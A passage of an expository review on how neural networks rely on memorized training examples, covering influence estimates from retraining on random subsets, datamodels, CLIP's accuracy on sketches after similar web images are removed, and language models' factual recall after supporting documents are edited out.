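When an example is the only one of its kind, the learner should memorize its label even though it may be wrong, because that label is still the best available guess. But memorizing a wrong label can do harm when there are many similar examples with correct labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of later work, cautions that memorization may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

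The theory also assumes that what a network learns from one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others. Feldman showed this for simple learners and thought it likely for deep networks. The evidence at the time was indirect. Differential privacy, a training technique that limits the effect of any single example, had lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. That would happen if the models could no longer memorize rare cases, but the noise the technique adds might also explain some of the drop.

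### Training thousands of models on random subsets

Testing the theory directly requires each training image's memorization score and its influence on each test image. Influence is how much more often a model gets the test image right when the training image is in the training set than when it is not. The memorization score is the training image's influence on itself.

Measuring these scores by leaving out one image at a time is impractical. Reducing the standard deviation of each estimate to 0.1 takes about 100 training runs without each image, or about 5 million runs for a training set of 50,000 images.

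Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the training set. Every run then provides information about every training image, whether the image was included or left out. Of 2,000 models, about 1,400 will have seen a given training image and 600 will not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on a test image estimates the training image's influence on it. The models also saw different sets of other images, but these random differences tend to average out. By Feldman and Zhang's error bound, 2,000 models give a typical error of at most about 0.05 for every pair of images. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

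The estimate differs from a leave-one-out effect because 30% of the other images are always missing too, so an image with a duplicate can still have a nonzero influence. In the earlier example, two interchangeable limes each had a leave-one-out effect of zero. If they were part of a large training set, a random 70% subset would lack the second lime 30% of the time. In those cases the answer would depend on the first, so its influence would be 0.3. With three interchangeable limes, each would have an influence of only $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

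Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15. They chose 0.25 simply as a substantial level of memorization. They chose the influence threshold to address selection bias, since the highest of millions of noisy estimates will include many that are high by chance. When they ran the search twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 new models each time, about 82% of the pairs found in either run at the 0.15 threshold also appeared in the other. The influence threshold excludes test images that depend on three or more interchangeable training images, so the counts below omit them.

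### What the models had memorized

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. Digits vary less than photographs and have more examples per class, which fits the low count for MNIST. An influence of 0.15 means that the model classifies the test image correctly 15 percentage points more often with the training image than without it, so the model would usually still classify many of the 1,462 ImageNet test images correctly if the training image were removed.

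Memorization was much more common than these pairs. About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of them and retrained, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 after removing the same number of images at random. They think the random removal did less damage because most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing to accuracy. The gap is modest, but the memorized group also contained mislabelled images and outliers, whose removal should not reduce accuracy. Since accuracy fell so little after nearly a third of the training set was removed, most correct answers did not need those images.

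Feldman and Zhang found stronger evidence on CIFAR-100 by removing only the training images in the pairs, as a group of at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and averaging the results over 100 training runs. Accuracy on the 888 associated test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and those 888 images accounted for 2.38 of them, so accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed. A learner that looks up similar examples would behave this way.

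Some of these pairs reflect flaws in the datasets more than rare subpopulations. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the images looked very similar but were not from the same series.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar pattern in text. They measured memorization with influence functions, which Usynin and colleagues consider less reliable for this purpose than retraining. In the most memorized tenth of negative film reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall, so the memorized reviews were unusual. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized training examples lowered test accuracy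 more than removing random ones.

### Predicting an answer from the list of training images

Larger groups of training images can support an answer even when no single image has much influence. To find them, Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels. A datamodel predicts the output of a trained network on one test image, using only a list of which training images the network saw. Theirs are linear:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

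where $S'$ is the set of training images used and each $\theta_i$ is a weight for one image. The output $g$ is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means that the answer is right.

To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Each network took about 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. For each test image, they recorded every network's margin, then fitted the 50,000 weights by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. On new random halves, the predicted margins correlated at more than 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those halves. Some of that correlation comes from the difference between easy and hard test images, but the relation also held for individual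 images. They had no explanation for why such a simple formula can summarize the training of a deep network.

Datamodels are closely related to Feldman and Zhang's estimator. If each model is trained on a random half of the data and there are enough models, that estimator gives the same weights, up to a scaling factor, as an ordinary linear regression on whether each answer was right. The margin contains more information than whether the answer was right, because it also measures how close the network came to changing its answer.

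Since the formula is a sum, the predicted effect of removing a group of training images is the total of their weights. If a test image has an average margin of 2.0 and its 20 largest weights add up to 2.2, the datamodel predicts that removing those 20 training images will make the answer wrong. The linear datamodeling score is named after this additive prediction.

### Finding the data support of 300 photographs

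That prediction might fail, because the datamodel was fitted to networks trained on random halves of the training set, not on the full set with a few chosen images removed. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used it only to guide a search for data supports, and retrained networks to check the results. For each of 300 random test images from CIFAR-10, they removed the 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images with the largest weights. They trained 20 networks after each removal, averaged their margins, and interpolated to estimate how many images they would have to remove for the average margin to reach zero.

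When they removed exactly that number and retrained, only 67% of the test images had a negative average margin. They then removed 20% more training images in each case, which raised the figure to 92%, and reported these larger sets as their estimates. For the 92%, retraining confirms that removing the set makes the answer wrong on average. A smaller set might do the same, so each confirmed estimate is an upper limit on the true data support.

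For about 20% of the 300 photographs, the estimate was under 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set. For about half, it was 250 or fewer. Each photograph has its own set of images, so deleting one group of 40 would not necessarily lower accuracy by 20 points. These answers are far more sensitive to which images are missing than to how many, since training on a random half of CIFAR-10, which removes 25,000 images, lowers accuracy only from 93.0% to 89.6%.

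Other ways of choosing the images did much worse. With the best of them, Ilyas and colleagues had to remove more than 600 images per photograph to flip 20% of the answers. A researcher relying on one of these methods would have greatly underestimated how much the answers depended on particular images. However, the influence functions in this comparison used only the last layer of the network, which is a serious handicap according to Feldman and Zhang's results. To save computation, Feldman and Zhang had trained one full network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This method found 38 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, whereas retraining whole networks found 18,099. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer changed little.

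Near-duplicates probably explain some of the smallest data supports. Ilyas and colleagues showed paid annotators CIFAR-10 test images alongside the training images with the largest weights. For roughly 10% of the test set, most annotators judged that one of the training images came from the same scene. Correct answers on those test images are weak evidence of how the model handles new photographs.

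Mislabeling training images has a larger effect than removing them. For half of the photographs, mislabeling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the answer. But this is weaker evidence that the answer depended on those images, because mislabeled images train the network on false information, whereas removing images only takes support away.

Removing chosen training images to see whether a model's answer changes has since become a standard test of attribution methods. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses a version that removes only images from the same class as the test image, so a method gains no advantage merely by favouring that class.

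### The same question for text classifiers

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for similar sets in five text classification tasks. They used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features were either word counts or embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the assumptions behind influence functions hold, and results should not vary meaningfully between runs if training reaches that solution.

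Yang and colleagues' algorithm estimates how removing each training example would change the predicted probability. It adds examples to a set, starting with the most influential, until their combined estimated effect is enough to change the model's answer. It then recalculates the estimates as if those examples were gone and looks for a smaller set among them. Yang and colleagues then removed the resulting set and retrained the model.

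| Task | Training examples | Average set size, word counts | Answers flipped, word counts | Answers flipped, BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 151 | 78% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 134 | 11% | 8% |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 345 | 91% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 | 60% | 44% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 18,000 | 177 | 91% | 68% |

The average sizes cover only the test texts for which the algorithm found a set. The low figures for essays show that the algorithm could rarely find one. They do not show that those answers were independent of the training data, because a set that flips the answer should nearly always exist. A model trained without any examples of one class has little reason to predict that class.

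Sometimes removing a single training example would have corrected the classifier's mistake. In one case, the classifier labelled a review as negative even though it praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". It would have labelled the review correctly without one negative training review, which called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews have little in common besides some vocabulary.

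A small data support does not by itself show that a model works by finding similar training examples. Removing a few training examples can also flip a logistic regression model's answer, though the model applies the same weights to every text and never looks up a stored example. If an answer is close to the boundary between two classes, a slight change in the weights can flip it. Yang and colleagues found that less confident answers tended to flip after fewer removals, although some confident answers also flipped after only a few.

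### Memorized examples in new combinations

According to the long-tail theory, memorizing a training example helps a model with test inputs that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) showed in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorization can also help with inputs unlike anything in the training set, if the model can combine what it has memorized.

They first proved this for a linear model whose inputs contain a few common features and occasionally a rare one. Suppose that each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, and that the model has learned from many examples that the common feature A adds 2 and the common feature B adds 3. The rare feature R appears once, with A, and the output is 7. The rare feature S also appears once, with B, and the output is 4. A model that fits both examples exactly must assign 5 to R and 1 to S, so it correctly predicts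 6 for R and S together, a combination it has never seen. A model that treated the two rare examples as noise instead of fitting them would get the combination wrong. The proof requires that most training examples contain no more than one rare feature, since otherwise the examples might not determine how much each rare feature adds. When the training outputs contain random errors, the error on a new combination grows with the number of features in it that appeared only once in training.

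Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on a task where each input was three images and the correct output was the sum of the numbers they stood for. Most of the images were handwritten digits. The researchers also chose ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, and assigned them the values 0 to 9. Each character appeared in only one training example. The test inputs contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

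Three of the networks processed each image separately before combining the results, and a fourth processed all three images together from the first layer. Zhou and colleagues trained each network with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorization. These are the losses on the test inputs:

| How the network combines the images | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
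|---|---|---|
| Separately, then a plain sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only the three that processed the images separately could use the memorized characters in new combinations, so memorization alone was not enough. Adding weight decay to those three networks raised their test loss by a factor of about 5 to 16. This suggests that memorization helped, but such a strong penalty may also have harmed the networks in other ways. The test reused the character images from training, so it measured recombination, not recognition of new drawings of the same characters. In a separate experiment in which the digit 9 was rare, the same three designs did well on new combinations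 that included unseen drawings of 9.

These networks are small, and their design builds in much of the solution by processing the images separately. Zhou and colleagues add that memorization can hurt performance on new combinations if a rare example is mislabeled or its rare feature happens to occur alongside an unrelated one. Even so, the character experiment shows that an answer can depend on a single training example and still involve a learned procedure. The network had only one example from which to learn a character's value, but it learned to add from thousands of others.

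## CLIP's recognition of sketches after similar images are removed

The photographs in the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets come from the same sources as the training photographs, so unsurprisingly some closely resemble training photographs. CLIP, an image recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to generalize further. It recognized objects in sketches and paintings much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet did, although nobody had trained it for those tests. One research group retrained CLIP in two studies to test whether this ability came from training images that resembled the test images. Accuracy fell slightly when the group removed only the training images closest to the test images, but accuracy on drawings and paintings fell by about half when it kept only photographs in the training set.

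### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP learns from images paired with text from the web. One network turns an image into an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its own caption more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. To classify an image $x$, one writes a caption $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose caption is closest to the image:

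$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\ \cos\big(f(x),\ g(t_c)\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text networks, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples for the task. The name can be misleading because the web data may contain many captioned pictures of dogs.

Before CLIP, researchers built several test sets to see how ImageNet classifiers handle unfamiliar images. One of them, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of about 51,000 sketches of the objects in ImageNet. Classifiers are usually much less accurate on these test sets than on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP models shrank this gap by up to 75%.

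CLIP's advantage seems to come from its training data. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with captions handled unfamiliar images no better than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. This result doesn't explain why training on web data helps. Varied data might teach a model features that carry over to new styles, or the web might simply contain many sketches like those in the test, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet.

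### Sketches with and without a similar training image

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second explanation on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 1,553 test sketches, compared with 18 for ImageNet's training set. To measure how well a training set covered a test image, the researchers took the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of its nearest training image.

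This similarity predicted accuracy well. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% of those with a near duplicate in the training data.

The researchers then retrained CLIP after removing images from a deduplicated, 200-million-image version of LAION. Removing the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not lower accuracy, and accuracy on sketches rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.2%. However, the sets of most similar images contained far more than near neighbours of the test sketches, so the result doesn't show how much the near neighbours contribute.

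### The similarity-gap method

To isolate the near neighbours, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet as a reference. For each test image $t_i$, they found the similarity of its closest ImageNet training image:

$$s_i = \max_{x\, \in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, x)$$

The researchers then removed every LAION image whose similarity to any test image exceeded that test image's cutoff, which is the test image's similarity to its closest ImageNet photograph. Suppose a test sketch of a dog has a cutoff of 0.6, and LAION contains images with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 to the sketch. This cutoff removes the first two images but not the third. The researchers call the full set of cutoffs the similarity gap. They also added ImageNet to the training data, so that each test image's nearest neighbour in the combined data was as similar to it as its nearest neighbour in ImageNet.

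The researchers removed similar training images separately for each of six test sets, then once for all six together, and trained a new CLIP model each time. The model trained before any removal used 201 million images.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removal for all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
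| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and positions) | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |

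One run removed the 12,352,759 images that resembled any of the six test sets. Accuracy then fell by more than about one percentage point only on the sketches and renditions. Smaller changes are probably noise, since accuracy on ObjectNet rose by more than a point in three of the runs that removed images resembling other test sets.

The loss of 5.4 points on sketches is small compared with CLIP's lead over ImageNet classifiers. Judging by the usual relation between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on sketches, an ImageNet classifier that gets 68% of photographs right should get roughly 14% of sketches right. The retrained CLIP model got 44.78%, though its closest training images were no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet's. The gap is smaller for a stronger ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, which got 77% of photographs and 28% of sketches right. Still, Mayilvahanan and colleagues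 had good grounds for concluding that near neighbours do not explain most of CLIP's accuracy. They thought that scale and diversity had let CLIP learn features that generalize better.

### Why a strong correlation went with a small loss

The correlation was across different sketches, while the retraining compared results on the same sketches with and without their near neighbours. A sketch with a near duplicate on the web may be easy to recognise for other reasons. People draw dogs more often than carburettors, so a test sketch of a dog is more likely to have a near duplicate. The web also contains many other drawings and photographs of dogs that a model can learn from. Removing the closest drawings would then do little harm, even if dogs were much easier to recognise than carburettors both before and after.

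The images left in the training set fit this account. After the removal for ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million LAION images still had a similarity above 90% of the cutoff for removal, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. The method made the nearest neighbours equally similar, but LAION still had nearly 70 times as many images just below the cutoff. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this large and varied group to strongly affect CLIP's performance. Like the second lime in the nearest-neighbour example, these images could replace the ones removed.

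The average loss may also hide larger losses on the sketches that had very similar training images, and it does not measure how well the training data supports any single sketch. The cutoffs also depend on the similarity measure, which came from a CLIP model. The researchers checked this measure against a larger CLIP model and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two models' nearest-neighbour similarities for sketches. However, they could not guarantee that they had removed every very similar image.

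Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, trained CLIP further on some image styles and tested it on others. In this setting, similarity to the closest LAION image was a weaker predictor to begin with, only somewhat related to accuracy. The closeness of a test image's embedding to that of its correct label before the extra training predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was almost zero for the images furthest from their labels and nearly perfect for the closest. But CLIP uses this same closeness to choose its answers, so the score largely measures whether the model could already classify the image correctly, and it doesn't identify the training images that made this possible.

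### Training on photographs alone

The 2023 experiment left most drawings in the training data. A model might learn from photographs what a dog looks like, learn from drawings of cats how sketches differ from photographs, and combine the two to recognize a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility but did not try to remove every sketch, because that would require a nearly perfect classifier of image styles, and it was unclear whether, for example, a tattoo should count as a sketch.

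A year later, the same group built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of real surfaces, while renditions such as sketches and paintings have flat or simplified textures. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set them strictly, so that about 98% of the images classified as natural, or as renditions, were classified correctly. The classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions among the 200 million LAION images, and left the rest, nearly two thirds, as ambiguous.

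The researchers also used these classifiers to check what the 2023 experiment had removed. Removing images similar to those in ImageNet-R had taken out 2.4 million clear renditions and left 13.3 million. At least 11 million remained even after the removal for all six test sets.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on the 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. For the tests, they used five sets of photographs and seven of renditions. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets, since about a tenth of a hand-labelled sample from one set of paintings turned out to be natural images. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned sets:

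| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs, so the model trained on natural images was not generally worse at recognizing objects. The researchers also compared models trained only on natural images with models trained on random LAION samples, at sizes from 4 million images upwards. On most rendition tests, the natural-image models consistently had about 40% of the accuracy of the LAION models. The researchers expect the same at larger sizes but could not test this.

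Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that this directly challenges their earlier paper. The earlier measurements still stand, because the two experiments tested different claims. Removing near neighbours tests whether CLIP needs a training image very similar to each test sketch, and most of its accuracy does not depend on having one. The later experiment removed the whole style to test whether CLIP can recognize drawings after learning only from photographs, which it does much less well. The earlier result therefore cannot show that CLIP generalizes to styles absent from its training data, because the tested styles were still in that data after the near neighbours were removed.

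Some ability carries over from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Style also may not explain the whole drop. The researchers did not match the objects in the two collections, so an object that people draw more often than they photograph would have lost many of its training examples when the renditions were removed.

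*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) provides weaker support. It reports that, after further training on ImageNet, CLIP performed worse on datasets that were less like ImageNet. Those datasets may differ in difficulty as well as style.

### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP combines what it learns from sketches of some objects with what it learns from photographs of others. They trained CLIP on photographs of every class, varied the other training images, and always tested it on the same held-out classes of sketches. Their training sets were much smaller than LAION, but the researchers could control exactly which combinations of object and style appeared in them.

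| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

The top and bottom rows independently reproduce the large gap between training on photographs alone and training with the tested style. But the model closed about 70% of that gap without seeing any sketches of the tested classes. Other styles helped even when the training data contained no sketches.

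Adding sketches of some of the possible classes to the training data lowered accuracy slightly compared with adding no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with those classes, and so chose one of them when shown a sketch of something else. Replacing these sketches with sketches of objects outside the possible classes raised accuracy by 8.8 points, which fits that explanation.

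They suggest that the same kind of recombination explains why accuracy held up in the 2023 experiment. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The similarity cutoffs did not depend on what an image depicted, so some sketches of the tested classes may also have remained in the training data.

CLIP can also combine familiar objects in new ways. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested models on matching captions to images when the objects involved had never appeared together in the training data, according to an automatic count. The models found the right image for a caption about as often as they did for familiar combinations. Success rose with the geometric mean of the number of training images containing each object:

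$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} f(o_j)\right)^{1/n}$$

If one object appears in 10,000 training images and another in 100, their geometric mean is 1,000, so a rare object pulls it down sharply. The count included an object only when it appeared in both the image and its caption. Some combinations classed as new may therefore have appeared in training images whose captions left an object out.

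In controlled experiments, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that a model's ability to recognize new combinations of familiar concepts depended on the variety of combinations in its training data rather than on the amount of data alone. Existing CLIP models did better than chance on the paper's tests but remained imperfect.

In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, recombination failed almost completely for Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes, along with photographs and other styles covering all the classes, correctly classified 50.7% of doodles of the classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% of doodles of the others. Removing style names from the training captions didn't help. Doodles shared fewer of the network's important neurons with other pictures of the same object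 than those pictures shared with each other. The model had apparently learned to recognize doodles partly separately from other pictures, so training on photographs of an object did little to help it recognize doodles of that object.

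## Factual answers after the supporting documents are removed

Recognizing a sketch of a dog doesn't depend on a definite set of training images, so it was hard to decide what to remove from CLIP's training data. Facts are easier to trace. For example, a language model probably learned that Dante was born in Florence from documents that mention both names. Researchers can count those documents, and they can also remove them and retrain the model. This lowers accuracy, but the retrained model still answers many questions correctly unless researchers also remove nearly every other mention of the names.

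### Counting the documents that mention both names

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the name in a question and the name in its answer, for two standard collections of factual questions. On one collection, the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The count for just one of the names predicted accuracy less well, and it had no relation to accuracy among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

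Later work on smaller models found the same pattern. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of four different designs on English Wikipedia. They fitted a curve for the chance that a model picks the right answer from a list:

$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is the number of sentences that mention both names, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly a model learns from repetition. For the best of the eight models, $\alpha$ was 0.12, so the curve gives a 34% chance of a correct answer after 10 sentences and 62% after 1,000. The fit is rough, since that model was right on 85% of the facts whose two names appeared together in at least 1,024 sentences. The curve also gives a 12% chance when no sentence mentions both names.

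Correlations between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of relevant training documents don't show that the documents cause the accuracy, since questions about rarely mentioned things may be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people who were given the relevant Wikipedia text, and the people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But finding an answer in a text is a different task from recalling it. Names that often appear together also tend to appear often in general, so the number of documents containing both names may partly reflect how well the model has learned each one.

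Kandpal and colleagues therefore also retrained a model. They sampled 100 questions at each frequency level, deleted every document that mentioned both names, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that had many such documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model had seldom known those answers. However, the deletion removed about 30% of the training text, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so some of the drop may reflect a weaker model overall.

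### Editing a short stretch of OLMo 2's training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller removals. They used OLMo 2, a family of open language models whose developers publish the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This let them return to a checkpoint, edit the documents that came next, and rerun that stretch of training. They did this at two points early in training for each of two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

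The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of simple statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The model saw each statement without its last part and ranked a list of possible answers by probability. A fact counted as learned at a checkpoint if the model first got it right there and kept getting it right at every checkpoint up to a much later one. This rule excluded most lucky guesses and left between 62 and 367 target facts in each experiment.

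For each target fact, they searched the stretch of data just before that checkpoint for documents containing both names. They replaced each one with an unrelated document from the next stretch, almost always of exactly the same length. The other documents, their order and the training settings stayed the same. The rerun lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version five times, including the unedited one, and compared the averages, because results vary between runs. They attribute this variation to splitting the work across many processors. They chose only facts that the original run got right, so any new run will probably get a few wrong, even without the edit. If they compared the edited runs with the original run alone, those errors would look like effects of the edit.

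Replacing the documents that mentioned both names changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch. Accuracy on the target facts fell in both models, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, so the edit had not made the model worse overall. When the replacement documents instead expressed the same kind of fact about other names, accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had evidently benefited from seeing these particular names together.

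Nadkarni and colleagues then replaced every document that mentioned either name. This completely suppressed learning of the target facts in both models, but it changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents and 28% to 53% of the text. The edit is too broad to identify which mentions mattered. For example, removing every document about France would remove the sentences about Paris, but also most of the model's chances to learn that France is a country with a capital.

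The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, moving documents that mentioned both names into an earlier stretch of training. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner. So documents that mention both names help a model learn a fact, but they are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient within a single stretch of training.

### Questions that do not connect two names

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues used two text-search methods to find relevant documents. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, and DPR compares embeddings. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question and averaged three runs. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and from two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. As before, they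 tested only questions that the model had just learned to answer.

| Model and benchmark | Unedited data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
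| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Retraining on unedited data still made 10% to 22% of the answers disappear, so a comparison with the original run would have been misleading. The OpenBookQA figures are the least certain because they are based on about 50 questions.

Replacing the BM25 documents always did more damage, probably because BM25 found better documents. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents found for the smaller model's facts and questions, checking whether each contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 10% to 61% did, depending on the benchmark and the search method. Its judgements agreed only moderately with a human's. If the searches returned that many unhelpful documents, they may also have missed helpful ones, although replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference in a preliminary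 test.

### Why answers survive

The simplest explanation for the surviving answers is that the model had already partly learned them, though this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in small models. Before the edited stretch, the model had trained for at least 1,500 steps on other data, some of which probably mentioned the same pairs of names. A little more training of any kind might then have been enough for it to answer correctly. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) removed supporting sentences from the entire corpus, and accuracy on well-supported facts still fell by less than 4 percentage points from about 20%.

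A model might also combine facts from different documents. If one document says that a company has its headquarters in Turin and another says that Turin is in Italy, the model could answer that the headquarters are in Italy even if no single document mentions both the company and Italy. Nadkarni and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

There is better evidence that models guess from the names themselves. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling her birthplace, or it may only be relying on her name sounding Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 statements often used to study how models recall facts, all of which GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on such shortcuts. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models from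 2023 also gave consistent answers about made-up people with randomly generated names, for whom there were no facts to recall.

The majority baseline does not account for this kind of guessing, because it gives the same answer for every name. ParaRel also contains facts such as "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari", which a model can complete by copying part of the question. Some of the accuracy that remained after documents with both names were removed is therefore probably guesswork, though the experiment doesn't measure how much. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted gives a 12% chance of a right answer when there are no matching sentences, and guessing can also explain part of that. They mention two other possible reasons, that their search missed some sentences and that related facts helped.

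### Removing a fact from one of two languages

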